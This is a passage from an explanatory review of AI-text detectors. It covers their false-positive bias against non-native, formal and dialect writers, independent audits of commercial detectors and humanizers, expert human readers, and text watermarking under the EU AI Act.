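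| ZipPy (measures how well a text compresses) | 0.262 | +0.135 |

The three large gaps all came from detectors that could hardly tell AI essays from human ones, or that tended to rate the human essays as more likely to be AI. Across all 16 detectors, the more accurate ones tended to show less bias of any kind (correlation −0.49), though with so few detectors this falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Anyone choosing a detector for accuracy would probably still avoid the most biased ones.

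Stowe and colleagues also used a regression to adjust for the length and perplexity of each essay. The adjusted figure compares a learner with another pupil whose essay is equally long and equally predictable, so it removes the effect of predictability, which Liang and colleagues proposed as the cause. After the adjustment, Binoculars and RADAR both rated learners as significantly more AI-like, although RADAR's raw gap had slightly favoured them. The raw gap is what affects pupils, because teachers see unadjusted scores.

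Seven detectors flagged non-White learners significantly more often than other pupils, while only one did so for White learners. But the sample had 9,443 non-White learners and only 1,221 White ones, and a gap of the same size is harder to confirm in a smaller group, so counting significant results exaggerates the contrast. Gender and race alone had little influence. Contrary to what one might expect, several detectors flagged pupils from better-off families more often than poorer ones.

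*Who Writes What* (Li and Wan, 2025) used 5,138 short essays by 2,569 writers, nearly all of them Asian learners of English, and had 12 models write matching essays for each. Binoculars correctly classified 94.8% of the texts linked to learners of English as a foreign language and 89.8% of those linked to native speakers. These figures combine human texts with AI imitations of each kind of writer, and because AI texts made up 92% of the collection, they mainly measure how well Binoculars caught the imitations. The results therefore only seem to contradict the findings above. Only 73 of the writers were native speakers, so the study gives little information about false flags in either group.

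### The same manuscript before and after editing

Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, compared a person's text with an edited version of the same text, whereas all the studies above compare different people. They obtained 135,389 documents that non-native writers sent to Wordvice, an English editing service, between 2018 and 2025, each with the version that a native-speaking editor returned. About half were academic papers and over a third were admission essays. The median document had 950 words.

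The company let its editors use AI tools to catch mechanical errors such as a wrong verb form, but not to rewrite. Most of the documents (104,752) date from 2018 to 2022, when very few people had access to a chatbot. Park and colleagues counted every flag on these documents as a false positive. The table gives the false positive rates of nine of their 13 detectors for that period.

| Detector | Before editing | After editing |
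|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| BiScope | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| MAGE (trained) | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| RADAR (trained) | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| RoBERTa (trained on GPT-2 output) | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Average log-likelihood | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The same manuscripts came out as almost all human or almost all AI, depending on the detector. Editing also raised some scores and lowered others. Scores usually moved further where editors changed more. For example, MAGE's average score fell by 0.032 in the least edited fifth of the documents and by 0.214 in the most edited fifth. But the amount of editing explained at most about 4% of the variation in how scores changed.

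A plausible reason for the rise in Fast-DetectGPT's score is that editors replace odd phrases with expected ones, which the detector counts as a sign of AI text. Smirnov found a similar effect with small grammar corrections, which raised a trained detector's AI probability for non-native essays by 0.15 to 0.21, about three times as much as for writing that was already fluent. Corrections to clean newspaper text barely changed the probability. Random damage to the text did not have this effect, so the cause was the gain in fluency.

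This seems to conflict with the TOEFL experiment, in which better English made flags less likely, but the two studies tested different changes to the writing. ChatGPT gave the TOEFL essays less common words, which made them less predictable, while correcting grammar makes text more predictable. A learner who makes many mistakes may thus be less likely to be flagged by such a detector than one who writes simple, correct sentences.

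### How far to trust those false-positive rates

The absolute rates in the table depend heavily on the cut-off Park and colleagues chose. They converted all 13 scores to a scale from 0 to 1 with formulas they chose and flagged everything above 0.5, instead of using each detector's recommended threshold. For the average log-likelihood, this flags every text whose average log probability is above −5, which means a typical token probability of only 0.7%. The manuscripts averaged about −3, or 5% per token. This cut-off would flag nearly any coherent English, so the 99.8% rate is not evidence about non-native writers in particular.

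For Fast-DetectGPT, the cut-off falls at a raw score of zero, close to the average that Shill and Nandi measured for human text. At a similarly naive cut-off of 0.5, Fast-DetectGPT has a false positive rate of 23.2% on general human writing, according to a RAID benchmark table reprinted by Li and Wan. The 25.2% for non-native manuscripts is about the same.

The same reprinted table raises doubt about the results for two of the trained detectors. It gives FPRs of 6.6% for the RoBERTa detector and 3.5% for RADAR, against 93.1% and 88.3% in the manuscript study. The pairs add up to 99.7% and 91.8%, close to the 100% one would expect if one team had swapped the detector's two output labels. Different texts could also explain the gap. The published formula for Binoculars has a related problem, since it gives a higher AI score to a higher ratio, although a low ratio indicates AI text. That may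 be a misprint. If it isn't, the average manuscript had a ratio of about 0.905, just above the usual cut-off of 0.901, and the FPR of 0.0% doesn't show how Binoculars would normally treat these writers.

Park and colleagues ran no AI-written texts through the detectors, so reversed scores would not have stood out. If the labels were reversed for RADAR and RoBERTa, the direction of the editing effect would reverse for those two detectors. The MAGE result also needs to be checked for reversed labels.

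The paper also gives two sets of rates for the years before ChatGPT. MAGE's rate falls from 16.7% to 7.6% in one table and from 21.9% to 8.9% in another. The two sets agree in direction, but the exact figures deserve little weight.

Even with perfect thresholds, the study couldn't measure bias against non-native writers, because it had no manuscripts by native writers to compare with. It does show that a human editor can change the verdicts of several detectors. Jeong works at Wordvice, which supplied the data, but the direction of any resulting bias is unclear because editing raised some scores and lowered others.

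### Formal writing by native speakers

If predictability is the cause, careful native writers should be wrongly flagged too, and Smirnov found that they are. Smirnov trained a detector based on the language model ELECTRA, and at its default threshold it flagged 70% of formal student essays by native speakers and 33.5% of articles from the *New York Times*. The detector's median AI probability was 99.5% for the formal essays, compared with 10.5% for text that a model had generated with much more randomness than usual.

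The false positive rate depends heavily on the threshold. The detector flagged 40% of the formal essays when its threshold was set to flag 1% of a reference collection of human answers, but 5.5% when it was set to catch 90% of familiar AI text. A public detector for ChatGPT text, also built on RoBERTa, flagged 56% of the essays at a nominal false positive rate of 1%. A school that trusts an advertised rate of 1% could therefore wrongly flag dozens of times as many students as it expects if they write more formally than the people in the vendor's sample.

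Smirnov also measured how often zero-shot scores rank a formal human text as more AI-like than an informal one. A score unaffected by formality would do so half the time.

| Score | Formal text ranked as more AI-like |
|---|---|
| Log-rank | 91% |
| GLTR | 87% |
| Average log-likelihood | 68% |
| Binoculars | 45% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 33% |

The first three use only predictability. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT also correct for context, which restores something like the denominator of the ratio, and they showed no bias against formal writing.

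Smirnov argues that trained detectors can't be fixed, because the predictability that lets them recognise text from unfamiliar models also makes them flag formal human writing. When set to catch 90% of the AI text from models outside its training data, the ELECTRA detector flagged 69% of formal human writing from unfamiliar sources, compared with 13% from a familiar source. None of the many repairs Smirnov tried removed the false flags without reducing detection or shifting them to another group. Smirnov also surveyed 56 public detectors and found none that did well on both detection and false flags, although one came very close.

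This pattern appears across the methods tested, but it doesn't prove that a better one can't exist. The results for Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT show that a detector can avoid one form of the bias. The 13% for familiar sources is consistent with ETS's experience, where the human writing used in training closely resembled the essays being judged.

### Short texts and fixed formats

Detectors make more errors on short texts for every group of writers, as the 50-word test by Shill and Nandi showed. Hao adds that asking whether a person or a program wrote a text makes no sense for a single word, since nobody could tell. Non-native writers may be more exposed to these errors because so much of what learners hand in is short exercises.

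A strict format can also make a text more predictable, but genre alone doesn't determine whether a text is flagged. Du and Koga discuss a study of letters that researchers had sent to a journal, which are short, formal texts with a fixed structure. They note that 97% to 100% of the original letters were classed as human. After ChatGPT had polished the letters, 75% to 85% were flagged.

Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, tested how the task affects detection scores for Russian texts. Four kinds of model wrote texts for 45 tasks, each in three versions, from a neutral specification to one that asked the model to avoid the usual signs of machine writing. The same model answered all three versions of a task, so only the instructions differed. Kirichenko scored the texts with an index of measurable features, a trained classifier, a zero-shot method and a language model acting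 as judge.

Changing the instructions lowered three of the four scores and raised the judge's, so the four can't all have been measuring the same thing. The disagreement is more interesting than the drops, which are unsurprising when a model has been told not to sound like one. The comparison used only machine-written texts, so it doesn't show how much a strict brief would raise a human writer's score. Kirichenko worked alone and owns one of the four procedures, but fixed the main analysis before computing any scores.

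Kirichenko's other findings apply directly to false-positive rates. In most of the trial splits, a program that knew only each document's source could separate human from machine texts perfectly, because the human texts came from archives and the machine texts from the models. A detector trained on such a collection could score well by learning features of the sources, without learning anything about authorship. In one case, removing the marks for bold or italic type changed what the software counted as a heading, and a confident "machine" verdict turned into "human" even though every word stayed the same. A writer accused because of an error like this would have no way to see what had caused it.

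### Disability and dialect

People often raise the same concern about neurodivergent writers, such as those with autism, ADHD or dyslexia, whose writing may be more formulaic or repetitive than average. The closest evidence comes from *BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025), a benchmark built at Superhuman, the company behind Grammarly. It groups school essays by many attributes, including whether the pupil has a recorded disability, and runs four open detectors on them at their default thresholds.

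Basu and colleagues report recall, which their discussion treats as the share of human texts that a detector correctly recognises as human. On that reading, E5, a small trained detector, recognised 19% of the essays by pupils with a disability and 37% of the others. The gap was smaller for Desklib (81% and 84%) and RADAR (65% and 66%), while ZipPy recognised more of the essays by pupils with a disability (26%, against 15% of the others). The label covers every kind of disability, from physical impairments to dyslexia, so these results neither show nor rule out that neurodivergent writers in particular face more false flags.

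The differences were more consistent for dialect. Three of the four detectors recognised short messages as human-written less often in African American English or Singaporean English than in Standard American English. RADAR recognised 72% of the messages in Standard American English, 52% of those in African American English and 25% of those in Singaporean English. The messages in each dialect came from a separate collection, though, so they may also differ in topic and length.

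All of these figures can show the direction of an effect at most. The paper states that it scored only human texts, yet it reports precision (the share of a detector's positive answers that are right) well below 100%, which would be impossible if every text were human.

### Which detectors the claims fit

The claim that detectors are severely biased against non-native writers fits the public detectors of early 2023 and, more generally, scores based only on how predictable the text is. Such scores also penalise native writers who write formally, so the bias is partly against predictable prose.

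It fits Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT much less well. Their raw gaps on the American school essays were small, and with a different scoring model Fast-DetectGPT's gap slightly favoured learners. But even a small gap can matter at a strict threshold, and Stowe and colleagues did not test one.

Desklib and DeTeCtive both learned from labelled examples, but Desklib's gap was close to zero and DeTeCtive's was large, so a result for one trained detector is weak evidence about another. Buyers would need to see the false positive rate on writing like the text they will check, at the threshold they intend to use. In these studies, most of the evidence on how commercial products classify learners' writing comes from the vendors or from versions more than three years old.

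Watermark detection should be the fairest method for non-native writers. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) argues that it avoids wrongly flagging them altogether, because the chance of a false match doesn't depend on the text. A simple vocabulary does not make a person's writing more likely to match the secret key. This argument is too strong, given the unlucky keys that Dao and colleagues found, but a provider can measure a key's error rate on learners' writing before choosing it.

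## Independent tests of commercial detectors and human readers

Most of the rewriting experiments used open detectors, which anyone can download and inspect, but schools and publishers mostly buy closed ones. Pangram, GPTZero, OriginalityAI and Turnitin keep their classifiers and training data private, so a customer sees only a label or a score. Outside auditors can still send texts of known origin to these products and count the mistakes. This tests the whole product, including the cut-off the company chose, which can't be tested by running open detectors such as Binoculars or RADAR.

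An audit can go out of date quickly, because a company can change its product without telling anyone. Audits from 2025 and 2026 cover at least three versions of Pangram. Many auditors test detectors on old published writing because they can be sure that no chatbot helped with it. But Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, explained in NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) that text from a language model's training data is unusually predictable to that model, so a detector that scores predictability may flag a published book. In late 2022, one detector labeled a passage from a 2019 book by the science blogger Janelle Shane as machine-written with 98.7% confidence.

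A trained detector can err in the other direction. If its makers trained it on the same published texts as examples of human writing, it will do better in the audit than on a student's unpublished essay.

### The tools of 2023

OpenAI withdrew its AI-text classifier for low accuracy in July 2023, less than six months after releasing it, according to the company's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023). The classifier had caught 26% of AI texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones, according to the news report *OpenAI Quietly Removes AI Writing Detector* (2023). At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 essays were AI-written, it would have flagged 26 of them along with 81 human essays, so about three quarters of its flags would have been wrong. Universities were already using other detectors. Turnitin's had checked 65 million essays in three months, according to Times Higher Education's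 *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns* (2023).

*Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text* (Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known audit of that period. Eight academics and a collaborator each prepared six texts. Each person wrote one in English and one in another language, which they translated into English with software. Neither of these texts had ever been online. ChatGPT wrote the other four. They left two of those unchanged, edited one by hand and put one through a paraphrasing program. Between March and May 2023 they ran all 54 texts through 14 tools, for a total of 756 tests.

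| Text | Verdicts clearly right | Verdicts wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human, written in English | 94% | 2% |
| Human, machine-translated into English | 69% | 11% |
| ChatGPT, unaltered | 66% | 21% |
| ChatGPT, edited by hand | 30% | 52% |
| ChatGPT, paraphrased by a program | 15% | 71% |

The remaining verdicts were unclear or only partly right. Turnitin did best, with 76% of its verdicts clearly right. It flagged none of the 18 human texts and missed none of the 18 unaltered ChatGPT texts, but it missed four of the nine edited ones and six of the nine paraphrased ones. Each tool was tested on only 18 human texts, so a tool that flagged none of them could still have a false positive rate of up to about 15%. Turnitin knew the researchers were running a test when it gave them access.

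GPTZero flagged nine of the 18 human texts, a false positive rate of 50% on this small sample. Weber-Wulff and colleagues call it unsuitable for universities because half of its positive results would be false accusations, but this confuses the false positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong. GPTZero also flagged 33 of the 36 ChatGPT texts, so 9 of its 42 flags were wrong, about 21%. In the published scores, all nine false flags were a middle verdict, that the text "may include parts written by AI". Six of the nine were on translated texts, where software had chosen the English words.

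A detector's false positive rate depends heavily on whether a middle verdict counts as an accusation. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran GPTZero and Pangram on application essays written before ChatGPT. Both products rarely labeled these essays "AI". Pangram's false positive rate was much higher when "mixed" also counted as AI use, and GPTZero's rose about tenfold when less confident verdicts counted as well.

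Weber-Wulff and colleagues also happened to submit a few texts twice. One tool rated a text as low risk and, five days later, as high risk. They didn't study this systematically, but a student can hardly answer an accusation if the tool might rate the same text differently a week later. The researchers concluded that universities should not use any of the 14 tools.

### Nearly 2,000 human passages in 2025

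Results for the best commercial detectors had improved a great deal by 2025. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, University of Chicago economists Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested Pangram, OriginalityAI, GPTZero and an open RoBERTa classifier trained on GPT-2 output. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020: 1,000 novel excerpts, 300 news articles, 192 résumés, 200 blog posts and 300 customer reviews. For every human passage, GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote one that matched it in topic and length.

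With a cut-off of 0.5 on each detector's scale from 0 to 1, Pangram flagged none of the human passages as AI, OriginalityAI flagged 0.1% and GPTZero flagged 0.7%. Pangram missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the AI passages, depending on the model that wrote them. GPTZero missed fewer than Pangram for three of the four models, but it had the most false flags, about 14 in 1,992 human passages. OriginalityAI missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4.

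Those misses came largely from the cut-off. OriginalityAI ranked Claude's novel excerpts above the human ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9999, but it gave many of them scores far below 0.5. Jabarian and Imas therefore also calculated, for each kind of text, the cut-off that maximised the true positive rate minus the FPR. At those cut-offs OriginalityAI missed no more than 5% of any group, and Pangram no more than 2%. Jabarian and Imas chose and tested the cut-offs on the same passages, which overstates every detector's accuracy, and a customer would need a labelled collection to calculate them.

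The RoBERTa classifier flagged 95% of the human passages. As with its results on non-native manuscripts, its output labels may have been swapped. Swapping them back would still leave it a poor detector, because its AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.78 depending on the kind of text, and reversing the scores would give 0.22 to 0.60.

Jabarian and Imas also separately tested passages under 50 words, about 160 human ones and as many from each model. OriginalityAI rejected some of them as too short. In any genre, Pangram flagged at most 2.5% of the human passages and GPTZero at most 3.3%. The highest miss rates on AI text were 22% for Pangram and 44% for GPTZero, both on news by Claude Opus 4, but these percentages suggest a group of only nine passages, of which Pangram missed two and GPTZero four. On short Amazon reviews, a larger group, Pangram missed at most 1.5% and GPTZero between 1.5% and 13%.

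The researchers then ran every AI passage through a commercial humanizer. Pangram missed at most 5% of the rewritten passages in any group and OriginalityAI at most 21%, while GPTZero missed between 26% and 77%. The test measured only whether passages evaded detection, and the humanizer didn't always preserve the content. In one printed example, it added a recommendation from a medical body that the original passage never mentioned.

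### A cap on false accusations

A score of 0.7 from one company's detector doesn't mean the same as 0.7 from another's, so comparing products at equal cut-offs can mislead. Jabarian and Imas propose that the buyer set the highest false positive rate (FPR) it will accept, which they call a policy cap, and compare how much AI text each detector misses under it. This is equivalent to comparing true positive rates at a fixed FPR. The ranges below cover the four models.

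| Detector | AI passages missed, cap of 0.5% | AI passages missed, cap of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1% to 0.35% | 0.05% to 0.3% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.8% to 23% | 0.4% to 14% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2% to 2.9% |
| RoBERTa | over 99% | over 99% |

Jabarian and Imas conclude that only Pangram can meet a false positive rate (FPR) cap of 0.5% without losing much of its ability to detect AI text. OriginalityAI came close, with an actual FPR of 0.55%, but missed a lot of text by Claude Opus 4. GPTZero can meet the cap only with a threshold so high that it flags nothing. Its FPR was 0.71% at every cut-off from 0.1 to 0.9, which means that about 14 human passages scored near the top of the scale, alongside most of the AI passages.

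A 0.5% cap permits nine false flags in 1,992 passages, and GPTZero had about 14, only about five too many. If its true FPR were exactly 0.5%, it would still produce 14 or more false flags in over one in ten samples of this size. The evidence that GPTZero can't reduce its false flags by missing more AI texts is stronger than the evidence that its FPR is above 0.5%.

Jabarian and Imas also tried a cap of 0.01%, or one false flag in 10,000 passages. Their collection is too small to test this cap, because a single false flag in 1,992 passages gives a rate of 0.05%.

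### Abstracts, light rewriting and another humanizer

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026), a University of Notre Dame study from a year later, reported a less favourable result. It used 642 published English abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, 306 from 2013 to 2015 and 336 from 2023 to 2025. Gemini 3 Flash made three further versions of each: a rewrite from the abstract alone, a rewrite with access to the whole article, and a new abstract written from the article. Karr and colleagues scored all the versions with Pangram and GPTZero at a cut-off of 0.5, put them through a commercial humanizer, and scored them again. The table shows the share flagged.

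| Text | Pangram, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstract | 0% | 0% | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| Rewritten from the abstract alone | 64.4% | 37.6% | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| Rewritten with the article to hand | 80.1% | 45.4% | 82.1% | 51.2% |
| New abstract from the article | 97.4% | 84.3% | 97.3% | 85.1% |
| All three AI versions, humanized | 1.5% | 4.0% | 3.4% | 3.9% |
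| Original abstract, humanized | 0.3% | 1.3% | 3.3% | 1.5% |

After humanizing, Pangram flagged 3.4% of the recent AI versions and 3.3% of the recent originals, so at this cut-off its verdicts were practically useless for telling them apart. The two products also agreed less with each other. The rank correlation between their scores fell from about 0.7 to between 0.1 and 0.2, and Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between verdicts beyond chance (1 is perfect), fell from about 0.5 to about 0.2. The humanized texts were longer and had a less varied vocabulary. As in the Chicago audit, nobody tested whether they kept their meaning, a serious omission for scientific abstracts.

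Karr and colleagues contrast the 9% to 15% flag rates for recent original abstracts with vendors' claims of false positive rates below 1%. The comparison is weak because some researchers have used AI on their abstracts since 2023, and Karr and colleagues decline to call these flags false positives. Flags were much more common in theology (27% for Pangram) than in chemistry (2%), and scores rose with the share of long and academic words. Bias against formal humanities prose may partly explain this pattern, but it can't be the whole explanation, because neither product flagged any of the 152 older abstracts in political science and theology. Either more authors in those fields now use AI, or their human prose has changed, or the older abstracts were easy to classify because the detectors had learned from similar texts.

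*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports that, in a larger sample of abstracts, Pangram flagged only 1 of 5,000 written by humans. But it labelled many AI-rewritten abstracts as fully human, from 26.5% in the social sciences to 45.2% in the health sciences, and the share depended strongly on which model version did the rewriting. A flag from that version of Pangram is therefore strong evidence that AI contributed to the wording, while the absence of a flag is weak evidence that it didn't.

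### Why the verdicts differ

The Chicago and Notre Dame audits had similar results on unedited human writing and, for Pangram, on text written entirely by AI. In both, Pangram flagged none of the older human texts and, at a cut-off of 0.5, missed under 3% of those AI texts. GPTZero missed about 15% of the AI-written abstracts in the Notre Dame audit but at most 3% of the AI-written passages in the Chicago audit, perhaps because the Notre Dame audit used a newer writing model or because abstracts are a more uniform genre.

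The disagreement is mostly about material that the Chicago audit left out. Its texts were either wholly human or wholly generated before humanizing, whereas Karr and colleagues focused mainly on human abstracts that a model had revised. Whether Pangram's 64% to 80% flag rate on these abstracts counts as catching AI use or accusing the innocent depends on whether the rules allow help with language. Karr and colleagues warn against comparing this rate with the 96% of humanized texts that escape detection as if both were ordinary error rates, though they draw a similar contrast in their abstract, where they say that honest editing is more likely to be punished than evasion. They also call the edits "light", but they told the model to make the prose better and more human-sounding, which allows far more than correcting grammar.

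These results still weaken one piece of advice from Jabarian and Imas. They suggest that schools set a strict cap on false positives, partly because students who use a model to correct their grammar would then be unlikely to be flagged. Pangram flagged none of the older abstracts, which meets the strictest possible cap, but it still flagged 64% of their rewritten versions. On the recent abstracts, raising the cut-off from 0.4 to 0.6 lowered the share of flagged rewrites only from 85% to 80%. A cap on errors for untouched writing does not keep a detector from flagging assisted writing, at least when the assistance goes beyond grammar.

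The humanizer results are harder to reconcile, since Pangram missed at most 5% of humanized texts in one audit and nearly all of them in the other. The audits used different humanizers and different versions of Pangram, which may explain the gap, since trained detectors do best against rewriting that resembles their training data. The cut-off may matter too, because Jabarian and Imas fitted cut-offs as low as 0.002 for some kinds of text, whereas Karr and colleagues used 0.5. Text length doesn't explain the gap, because Pangram caught rewritten customer reviews of about 80 words in the Chicago test, while the humanized abstracts in the other audit averaged 229. An audit against one humanizer is therefore poor evidence of how a detector will do against another. Jabarian and Imas expect such results to change and recommend regular public audits, like the stress tests that regulators run on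 banks.

Rewriting by hand seems to help AI text avoid detection much less than a good humanizer does. NPR describes a June 2026 comparison of four detectors on 160 academic papers. Pangram identified AI use in 37 of the 40 papers where a person had rewritten AI text, and in 37 of the 40 that combined human and AI writing.

### Readers who use ChatGPT every day

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid nine native English speakers to judge whether articles were AI-generated and explain their decisions. Each round had 30 articles from American newspapers and magazines and 30 AI articles with the same titles and similar lengths. The four readers who rarely used chatbots, or never used them for writing, caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing. Their average confidence was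 still 4.0 out of 5.

The other five often used chatbots for writing or editing. They judged 300 articles over five rounds. The AI articles came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o with paraphrasing, and OpenAI's o1-pro with and without humanizing. For the humanized articles, o1-pro was told to avoid the signs of AI writing that the readers had listed. The readers' majority vote was right on 299 of the 300 articles. The table gives the share of AI articles caught in three of the rounds.

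| Reader or detector | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro, humanized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experienced readers | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pangram | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 100% | 47% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 100% | 57% | 23% |
| Binoculars (higher-accuracy setting) | 100% | 60% | 7% |

By majority vote, the readers flagged none of the 150 human-written articles as AI-generated. Pangram flagged three. Its mode for humanized text flagged four and caught 97% of the humanized articles.

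Individual readers were less reliable than the vote of all five. One caught only 17% of the plain o1-pro articles and none of the humanized ones, because they took contractions and slang as signs of human writing. Another wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the Claude round. A teacher judging alone has no other readers to correct a bad guess. Russell and colleagues noticed one excellent reader in a first trial and then recruited four more with a similar background, so the result shows what some people can do, not how well heavy users of ChatGPT do on average.

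The experienced readers mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations and sentence structure in 36%, but they also noticed when every expert in an article sounded the same or the writing was predictable. The inexperienced readers took any rare or elegant word as a sign of AI. They also expected people to write more correctly than machines, when the reverse is true.

Paying five readers $2 each to vote on a text costs $10, while Pangram cost about two cents for an average passage in the Chicago audit. Human readers are therefore too expensive for checking every essay, but not for checking the few that might lead to a penalty. Unlike a score, a reader's judgment can also come with reasons that an accused writer can respond to.

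Russell and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the readers' list of clues and had it judge the articles. It caught 78% of the AI articles but only 3% of the humanized ones, and it flagged 11% of the human articles. Newer models are much better. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), the strongest general-purpose models matched trained detectors, with a false positive rate near zero on 9,687 human documents. One of them, Sol, cost $27 per 1,000 documents, against $376 for Pangram's version 4.1. Small models still do badly. GPT-5 Nano, which Karr and colleagues also tested as a detector, flagged 47% of the abstracts from before ChatGPT.

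### How editors and universities use the scores

Detectors are now used well beyond classrooms. NeurIPS, a major AI research conference, worked with Pangram to screen position papers submitted in 2026. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that Pangram also has agreements with NewsGuard, which rates news outlets, and PubShield, which scans manuscripts for publishers. Semafor's *Textual sleuths fight AI slop with Pangram* (2026) mentions a lucrative book deal that collapsed partly because of the tool.

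In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer points out that many people read Pangram's "100% AI" as 100% certainty, when it is an estimate of how much of the text a model wrote. He also finds it suspicious that so many results are exactly 0% or 100%, since much published AI writing is probably a mixture of human and AI text. That is an impression from his own use, but the Notre Dame audit fits it. Few abstracts can have scored near the middle of the scale, because moving the cut-off from 0.4 to 0.6 hardly changed the number of flags.

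*Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (2023) drew on case studies, newspaper articles and students' accounts to argue that universities should teach critical and ethical use of AI instead of relying on detectors. Karr and colleagues would let universities open an inquiry because of a detector's flag, but not decide the case on it. They want universities to look at drafts, revision histories and the student's own explanation of the work, and to check privacy law before uploading essays to an outside company. Weber-Wulff and colleagues argued in 2023 that plagiarism software can show a student the copied source, whereas an AI detector gives neither side any evidence to verify.

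Publishers face the same problem with less time to investigate. NPR reports that the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* received about 1,100 submissions a month in 2021 and twice as many by February 2023, when it had to temporarily stop accepting stories. Its editor, Neil Clarke, doesn't screen manuscripts with detectors but thinks some could help overwhelmed editors who check the findings themselves. He would reject a suspect story without accusing its author. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, compared the climate that detectors create to a witch hunt and warned that a falsely flagged author can lose a contract and a reputation.

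Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, sent a writing sample to a prospective client, who replied that several detectors had flagged it. McGraw told NPR that she had written every word. The client turned her down, citing experience and fit, so it is unclear whether she lost the job because of the flags. She now avoids certain words and em dashes, and sometimes leaves out commas, hoping that the inconsistency will make her prose look human.

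## Watermarks in Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, and the EU rules

Researchers added most of the watermarks in the experiments so far to open models. Google has used one in a product the longest. It has marked text from its Gemini models with SynthID-Text since 2024, according to Every's *Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026). OpenAI also built a text watermark but did not release it. It explained in 2024 that people could defeat the mark by translating a text or having another model reword it, and that a watermark might stigmatise non-native speakers who use AI as a writing aid.

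European law has since taken that choice away from companies that serve the EU. Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires providers to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form. The duty applies to systems launched on or after 2 August 2026, and older systems had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only "as far as this is technically feasible". That qualification matters for text because Zhang and colleagues' theorem suggests that no watermark in the wording can survive every attack.

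### What the Code of Practice asks for

The Act leaves the method open. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in June 2026 and drafted by working groups under Kalina Bontcheva and Anja Bechmann, fills in the details. Signing is voluntary and is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the law. About 190 organisations had signed by August, according to Anthropic.

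For images, audio, video and text inside a file, signatories normally have to use both metadata and an imperceptible watermark in the content itself. The metadata records that AI made or changed the content, and is digitally signed so that tampering can be detected. Plain text copied out of a chat window can't carry metadata, so signatories only have to watermark it, which leaves no second mark if rewriting weakens the watermark.

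Signatories to the Code must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens (roughly 150 words). Because the mark may be less reliable at that length than in very long text, the Code allows providers to restrict detection to verified experts. It also calls for providers to test their marks against operations including paraphrasing and cycles of translation. The date for shared access to detection is 2 February 2027.

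No recognised benchmark for such tests exists yet. Until one does, signatories may use their own documented tests to show that they comply, and the authorities that enforce the Act can review those tests. Regulators may therefore see much more than the public, which sees only the figures that companies choose to publish.

### The Commission's study of marking methods

The European Commission also paid for an independent study, *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), which it published in May 2026. The study compared five types of method, including watermarks, metadata, logs of a model's output and detectors that need no mark. It found that for each of the Act's requirements, at least one method comes close to meeting it, but no single method meets them all.

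Puccetti's main reason is that robustness conflicts with protection against forgery, because a watermark that survives editing also survives malicious editing. If a model writes a page of watermarked advice about storing food and somebody changes "do not refreeze" to "refreeze", nearly all of the watermark remains, so a detector would attribute the dangerous page to the model's company. A digital signature over the exact wording would expose the change, but Ng and colleagues found that anyone can remove such a signature by altering the text.

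Combining a watermark with signed metadata helps only partly, because a forger can strip the metadata, edit the text and pass it on with the watermark still in it. Puccetti still recommends the combination for general-purpose text generators, with logs and ordinary detectors as possible additions.

The study also notes that Article 50(2) makes an exception for AI that only assists a writer, but that nothing defines assistance. Puccetti suggests that it may cover standard editing and grammar correction of human-written text. A watermark alone can't show whether the exception applies, because it is added to whatever words the model picks, whether the model is correcting a letter or writing a new one.

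### Claude: a version of SynthID-Text, used worldwide

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that new Claude models would carry a version of SynthID-Text. The company has not published its exact production settings, as Every notes, so outsiders' measurements of the published scheme are only a rough guide to Claude's watermark.

Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models that now carry the watermark, including some released before the August deadline. For six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable when a developer changes the settings that control how often the model picks less probable words. Anthropic doesn't explain why, but part of the reason is probably that a developer can make the model always pick its most probable word, which leaves the watermark no choice to influence.

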